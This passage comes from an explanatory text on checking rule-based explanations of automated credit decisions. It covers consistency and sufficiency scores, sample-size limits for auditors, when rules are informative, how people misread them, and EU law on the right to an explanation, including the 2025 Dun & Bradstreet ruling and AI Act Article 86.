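| What to state | For the lender |
|---|---|
| source of the test inputs | all possible combinations |
| fidelity and number of test inputs | 7 of 8 |
| fidelity of the best constant answer | 5 of 8 (always approve) |
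| fidelity for each class | approvals 4 of 5, rejections 3 of 3 |
| accuracy of the rules and the model on true outcomes | unknown without repayment records |
| number and length of the rules | two rules with one literal each |
| inputs that match no rule, or conflicting rules | none |
| rules proved or refuted | approval rule proved; rejection rule refuted by the applicant with an income, no debt and no guarantor |
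| fidelity on a group with a different mix of inputs | 3 of 4 among applicants without a guarantor |

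## Checking an explanation given by the model's owner

Lenders often give applicants, auditors and courts a rule but don't let them query the model. A single applicant can check only whether the rule fits their own data and decision. Several applicants can check more by comparing their data, rules and decisions, because a rule given to one applicant should also match the decision for any other applicant who meets its conditions.

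### Comparing letters

Suppose six people who applied to the lender with three features pool their data, their decisions and the reasons in their letters.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Guarantor | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | approve | income |
| B | yes | no | yes | approve | income |
| C | no | yes | yes | approve | guarantor |
| D | yes | yes | no | reject | debt |
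| E | no | yes | no | reject | debt |
| F | no | no | no | reject | no income |

D has an income but was rejected, so "income, so approve" is false. C has a debt and no income but was approved, which refutes both reasons for rejection. "Guarantor, so approve" is the only reason that these cases don't refute.

Dasgupta and colleagues turn such comparisons into two scores. Consistency is the probability that another person who was given the same reason got the same decision. Sufficiency, introduced in the previous section, counts everyone who satisfies the reason, whatever their own letter says. The same formula estimates both from n cases:

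estimate = (1/n) × the sum over all cases i of (Mᵢ − 1) / (Nᵢ − 1)

For consistency, Nᵢ is the number of people with the same reason as person i. For sufficiency, Nᵢ is the number of people who satisfy that reason. Mᵢ is the number of those people who got the same decision as i. Both counts include i. A case with Nᵢ = 1 adds 0 to the sum.

Three of the six applicants have an income, and the lender approved two of them, so A adds (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1/2 to the sum for sufficiency. The average over all six is 7/12, or 58%. The estimate for consistency is 4/6, because A and B agree, D and E agree, and nobody else got the same reason as C or F. A low score can therefore mean bad explanations or too few cases for the auditor to compare.

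High consistency is weak evidence that a rule holds. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a rule that Anchors produced for a model that predicts people's incomes. The model predicted a low income for all 2,364 people who received this rule as their explanation, so its consistency was 1. But 7,438 people satisfied the rule, and the model predicted a high income for 389 of them. With a stricter precision threshold, Anchors produced a rule with only 35 exceptions among 1,690 people, but only 53 people received that rule as their explanation.

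The mean squared error of the estimate is at most

4/n + (the sum over all rules of p × e^(−(n−1)q))²

Here p is the share of people who receive a rule. For sufficiency, q is the share who satisfy that rule, and for consistency, q equals p. The second term accounts for rules that appear too rarely to check. With 1,000 cases and 100 equally common rules, this term is negligible, and the typical error is at most about 0.06.

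The number of cases needed grows with the number of different rules. In one test, a decision tree with 2,048 paths served as both the model and its own explanation, so both scores should have been 1. The estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 cases. If every person gets a different explanation, the estimate stays at 0 however good the explanations are. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that no other estimator can solve this problem, because on any finite sample a perfect explainer can look exactly like one that scores 0.5.

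### Rules too narrow to audit

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied an auditor who sees a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations. The auditor wants to know what share of the explanations are wrong for more than a tolerable fraction of the inputs they cover. The number of cases needed depends mainly on the smallest coverage of any rule.

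As with Anchors, a rough calculation shows that 59 covered cases without an exception are enough to support a precision of 95% with 95% confidence. An auditor who can't choose the cases has to wait for that many to turn up.

| Coverage of the rule | Cases needed, on average, to find 59 that it covers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 590 |
| 1% | 5,900 |
| 0.1% | 59,000 |
| one in a million | 59 million |

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that no auditing method can manage with one or two cases per rule for every model, even by pooling the results for thousands of rules. For any method, there are a model and a set of simple rules, each with one range per feature, for which the method has at least a one in three chance of a wrong estimate unless it gets a number of cases that grows almost in proportion to 1/coverage. They also describe a method that needs a number of cases proportional to 1/coverage,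 so there is little room for improvement. The constants in the first proof are too small to give auditors a usable minimum, and many real models may be easier to audit than the worst case.

An explanation can cover very few inputs when there are many features. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the inputs lie on three concentric spheres, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. Each explanation is a linear formula meant to hold within some distance of its input. For an input on the outer sphere, the formula is either wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs it covers or covers at most one in 3^(d−1) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect a similar problem with Anchors on images, but they consider its rules auditable for tables with few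 features.

Proved rules can also be too narrow to test on other cases, since those for neural networks often cover only the input they came from. A lender could prove such a rule for each applicant, and applicants who compared their explanation letters would never find another person it applied to.

More access to the model removes this obstacle. An auditor who can query the model can generate inputs that satisfy the rule, so 59 queries are enough whatever the rule's coverage. However, the precision measured this way applies to the auditor's own mix of inputs. An auditor who has the model's parameters may be able to prove or refute the rule with a solver. In both cases, the auditor should also rerun past applications to check that the owner has supplied the model that made the decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't guarantee that explanations are trustworthy,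 and that such a guarantee requires an independent auditor with more access. They add that passing their audit is only a minimum requirement. An owner can choose a rule set that makes an unfair model look fair.

### Whether a rule excludes anything

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person can conclude with certainty from an explanation. Like Liu and Lorini, they start from the set of models that the person can't rule out. Learning one decision shrinks this set, and the explanation may shrink it further. The explanation is informative if, for a randomly chosen group of other people, there is some chance that it rules out at least one combination of decisions about them that was possible before.

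Suppose a lender explains an approval with the rule "income above 30,000, so approve" and states a precision of 95%. The applicant knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth. For any thousand other people, a deep enough tree can produce any combination of approvals and rejections by isolating each person in a tiny region of the feature space, and it can still approve 95% of everyone the rule covers. The applicant therefore can't use the rule to rule out any set of decisions for those people. Günther and colleagues proved that this remains true for any finite number of such non-overlapping rules.

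A rule with a precision of exactly 1 is informative because it excludes every combination in which the lender rejects someone the rule covers. A less precise rule is also informative if the applicant knows a limit on the tree's depth. Suppose the tree asks a single question about income, incomes are evenly spread, and the rule "income from 40,000 to 60,000, so approve" has a precision of 75%. Then the tree approves either everyone above 45,000 or everyone below 55,000. In both cases, it approves someone who earns 50,000.

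This standard is very strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. An applicant who learns that a rule has a precision of 95% can still expect the lender to approve about 95 of every 100 random people the rule covers. Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions to future research. Their theorem also assumes numerical features. For the lender with eight possible applicants, a precision of 3/4 for "income, so approve" does rule out that the lender approves all four applicants with an income.

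For high-risk decisions, they recommend that explanations come with further information, such as the model's complexity. An applicant without access to the model would have to take that information on trust as well.

### How people read rules

Günther and colleagues argue that people use explanations to guess how a model treats other cases. A doctor may use a list of feature weights to guess how the model's output would change if one of the patient's measurements changed. Guessing from a rule in this way is reasonable as long as the other case satisfies the pre-condition.

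The 2018 user study by the inventors of Anchors is encouraging on this point. The 26 participants, students with some training in machine learning, predicted a model's decisions on new inputs with higher precision and less effort after seeing rules from Anchors than after seeing feature weights or no explanation. They could also answer "I don't know", which is correct when the rule doesn't cover an input. But nobody prompts an applicant who receives a letter to consider that answer. The more recent experiment by Baer and colleagues didn't use rules.

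Neither study separately tested whether people mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one. This error seems likely, because "if" often means "only if" in everyday speech. A child who hears "if you tidy your room, you can go out" understands that an untidy room means staying in.

Suppose the lender rejects an applicant who has a debt, no income and no guarantor, and gives the reason "debt and no guarantor, so reject". The rule is sound, but if the applicant concludes that the debt was necessary for the rejection, they may pay it off and apply again. The lender would then reject them because they have neither an income nor a guarantor. To prevent this, the lender would have to state which changes lead to approval.

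### The right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) described it as unsettled how far this requires an explanation, and predicted that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to decide. The court did so in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

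A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must enable her to understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the actual assessment differed from the one the company reported to her, the company must also explain the difference.

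The case also concerned how she could check the explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula and a list of scores calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers. She could then have compared cases, much like the six applicants above. The Court of Justice did not adopt this proposal. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority or court may therefore get the access that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider necessary, even if the applicant does not.

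Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to a legal opinion for the Austrian government (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*), the right covers credit scoring and is meant to reach further than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. It can apply when a person makes the final decision but bases it on the system's output. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

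In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone Article 86, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to this group until December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore expects the right to have practical effect from that date.

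The same work reports that the United States has no general right to an explanation, although lenders there must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023, the federal consumer finance regulator interpreted this to mean that lenders can't use a model's complexity as an excuse for not explaining a refusal. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains.

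### Logical explanations that could satisfy the Court

The Court did not discuss logical explanations, so their status under the ruling is a matter of interpretation. A complete rule set would be acceptable for the lender whose model uses three features, but one with hundreds of rules would hardly be concise. A rule found by sampling is short, but if it has counterexamples among real applicants, it doesn't describe the principles actually applied.

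An abductive explanation is true of the model, but it can leave out data the model used, as the proved rule for the pit viper leaves out the venom. It also doesn't show what would have changed the result. The contrastive explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues, which include the conditions under which a change is certain to work, come closest to what the Court suggested.

A letter to a rejected applicant with an income, a debt and no guarantor could combine several of these elements. It would state that the lender used data on income, debt and guarantors, that it rejects everyone with a debt and no guarantor, and that the applicant would have been approved with the same income and either no debt or a guarantor. These statements are all true of the model, and an authority with query access could check them all with eight queries.

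Such a letter may not exist for a large neural network, where a proved explanation can involve hundreds of features. The Court held that complexity doesn't release a company from its duty to explain, so a lender that can't write such a letter may have to use a simpler model.
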